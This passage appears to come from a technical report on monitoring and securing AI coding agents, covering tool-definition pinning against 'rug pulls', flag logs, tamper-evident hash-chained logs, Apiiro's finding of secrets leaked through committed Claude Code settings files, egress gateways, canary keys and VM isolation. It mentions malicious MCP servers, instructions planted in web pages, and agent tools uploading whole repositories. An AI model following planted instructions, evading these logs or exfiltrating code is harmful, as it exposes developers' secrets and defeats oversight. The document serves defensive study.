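Pinning a tool means accepting only one exact version of it. A harness can do this by hashing the tool's name, description and input format when the user approves it, then comparing the hash at each connection. This would catch what Invariant Labs calls rug pulls, in which a tool's description changes after approval. For local tools, package managers such as npm already record exact versions and hashes of the code and dependencies in a lock file. Neither method can detect a remote server that changes its code but keeps the same description.

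A digital signature shows who published a definition and whether anyone has changed it since. Sigstore, an open-source system for signing software, can sign any file, including a saved list of tool definitions. But a valid signature doesn't mean the contents are harmless. The copy of Claude Code with the hidden markers carried Anthropic's signature, and the author of postmark-mcp could have signed the malicious version himself.

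Tool definitions take up a few kilobytes and usually contain nothing private. The main drawback is the demand on users' attention. Kraishan's figures suggest that such changes are common, so a harness that asked users to approve every one would interrupt them often. Many would probably start approving changes without reading them.

Grok Build also supports an allowlist of MCP servers. Its rules can contain wildcards, which match many names at once, so a broad rule could admit a server that nobody has reviewed.

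#### Server-side flags

A flag log records each setting the vendor's server sends and when it changes. An intercepting proxy can create one today for programs that accept its certificate. In cereblab's captures, Grok Build's flags appeared in the reply from `/v1/settings`, so saved copies from before and after 13 July dated the change to within a few days.

Such logs can be small. If Claude Code refreshes its flags every 60 seconds, as Antunovic reports, an eight-hour session produces 480 replies, but a log needs only the first reply and any that differ from the previous one. The replies may contain account details or show that a user is part of an experiment.

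One user's log doesn't show what the vendor sent to other users. A vendor could publish a dated list of the flags that affect data collection and say who receives each value. According to The Hacker News, xAI discussed its change on X but did not publish a security advisory or a changelog entry.

#### Records outside the agent's reach

Unlike local transcripts, events that have already reached a separate server are safe from a malicious command on the developer's machine. Grok Build, like Claude Code and Codex, can export events through OpenTelemetry. Tech Dev Notes describes an option for Grok Build and the server to identify each other with certificates.

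The receiving server can make later tampering visible with a chain of hashes. If rᵢ is the latest record and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, the new hash is:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Changing an old record changes every hash after it. If the company keeps a recent hash somewhere else, an administrator can't rewrite the earlier part of the log without leaving a mismatch.

The harness still controls which events are sent. A system-call recorder that runs with administrator rights is a useful second source because it doesn't rely on the harness to report every event. Both methods let an employer collect a detailed record of its developers' work, and system-call records can become very large.

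### Apiiro's count of exposed secrets

Full logs create a new place from which secrets can leak. The security company Apiiro showed that even a small record of approved commands can do this. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* explains how it happens:

1. Claude Code asks for permission to run a command that contains a password or key.
2. The user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again".
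3. Claude Code saves the exact command, including the secret, in `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder.
4. Someone commits the file and publishes the repository.

Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file in 103,617 GitHub repositories. Copies in 1,994 of those repositories, or about 1.9%, contained a total of 2,539 secrets. Most of the affected repositories belonged to individual developers, but Apiiro also identified 63 organisations. The secrets included an administrator's cloud key and login details for a medical-records database.

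Claude Code tries to prevent this by adding the file to the user's global Git ignore list. Apiiro points out that this list isn't copied with the project to another machine and doesn't affect a file that someone has already committed. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that Claude Code ignores the file automatically when it creates it, so people must have created and committed these copies by hand. But in 539 of 1,105 repositories with exposed secrets, Claude co-authored the commit that changed the file, so manual mistakes don't seem to explain every case. Cybernews doesn't explain why this count covers 1,105 repositories instead of 1,994.

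The count supports the objection to full prompt logs, which contain far more than approved commands. Apiiro also found secrets in transcripts and memory files that developers had committed. Automatically removing secrets before storage would help only partly, because common scanners look for recognisable key formats and often miss ordinary passwords in commands.

However, these secrets became public because the file was inside a project that someone published. A log on a restricted server wouldn't be exposed that way, though it would be a more valuable target for a thief. A reasonable compromise is to keep the vendor's prompt, the tool definitions and the project's instruction files for a long time, since they seldom need to contain secrets and often explain why an agent acted. File contents and command output could stay encrypted and be deleted sooner. Investigators who started late might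 then be unable to recover an instruction planted in a web page, but they could still recover one from a project's Git history.

In a test project that contains only canaries, investigators can log everything without this problem.

### Prevention that also helps detection

#### Restricted egress

An allowlist blocks connections to unknown servers and gives the investigator a short list of failed attempts to examine. In Lan and colleagues' allowlist test, for example, the blocked requests exposed the attack.

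A list of server names wouldn't have stopped Grok Build's uploads, because the uploads used the same host as the conversation with the model. A gateway that decrypts traffic could have allowed requests to `/v1/responses` and blocked those to `/v1/storage`. Such a gateway has access to all the code that passes through it, so the company has to protect the gateway as carefully as the repository. Features that bypass the gateway, such as Claude Code's check for fast mode, may also need exceptions.

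Turning off a feature can be simpler than filtering its traffic. Smith (2026), in *Your AI Coding Assistant Has the Keys to the Repo*, advises companies to find out whether they can disable default cloud and indexing features centrally. They should then check the traffic, because users can easily misunderstand what a setting controls, as happened with xAI's `/privacy` command.

#### Secrets out of reach

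Using Claude Code's managed settings to block the agent's access to a folder also helps detection, because any attempt to get around the block is worth investigating. If a task needs credentials, Apiiro recommends keeping them in a secrets manager and referring to them through environment variables, which are named values that programs can read. This keeps a password out of the saved command, but a malicious script in the same session can often read those variables, as in Mozilla's demonstration.

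It is safer to give the agent a fake key and have a proxy outside the agent's control replace that key with the real one, only in requests to the intended service. The fake key also works as a canary. If it appears in a request to any other server, the investigator knows that someone or something tried to use it or send it there.

#### Isolation

A virtual machine can contain the whole agent, including its hooks and the local MCP servers that the Codex sandbox doesn't cover. It also makes traffic easier to attribute, because a process that moves from the agent to a background service, as in Elastic's case, stays inside the same machine. The host can record the machine's traffic from outside, and if nothing else runs inside, all of that traffic comes from the agent or the operating system.

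Isolation doesn't protect the project that the agent has to work on. Grok Build and ZCode both collected repositories with their Git history, and a virtual machine with normal internet access wouldn't have stopped this. A developer can give the agent a shallow copy, which contains the current files but little or none of the history. The agent then can't search old commits for the cause of a bug, so this works best for tasks that concern only the current code.
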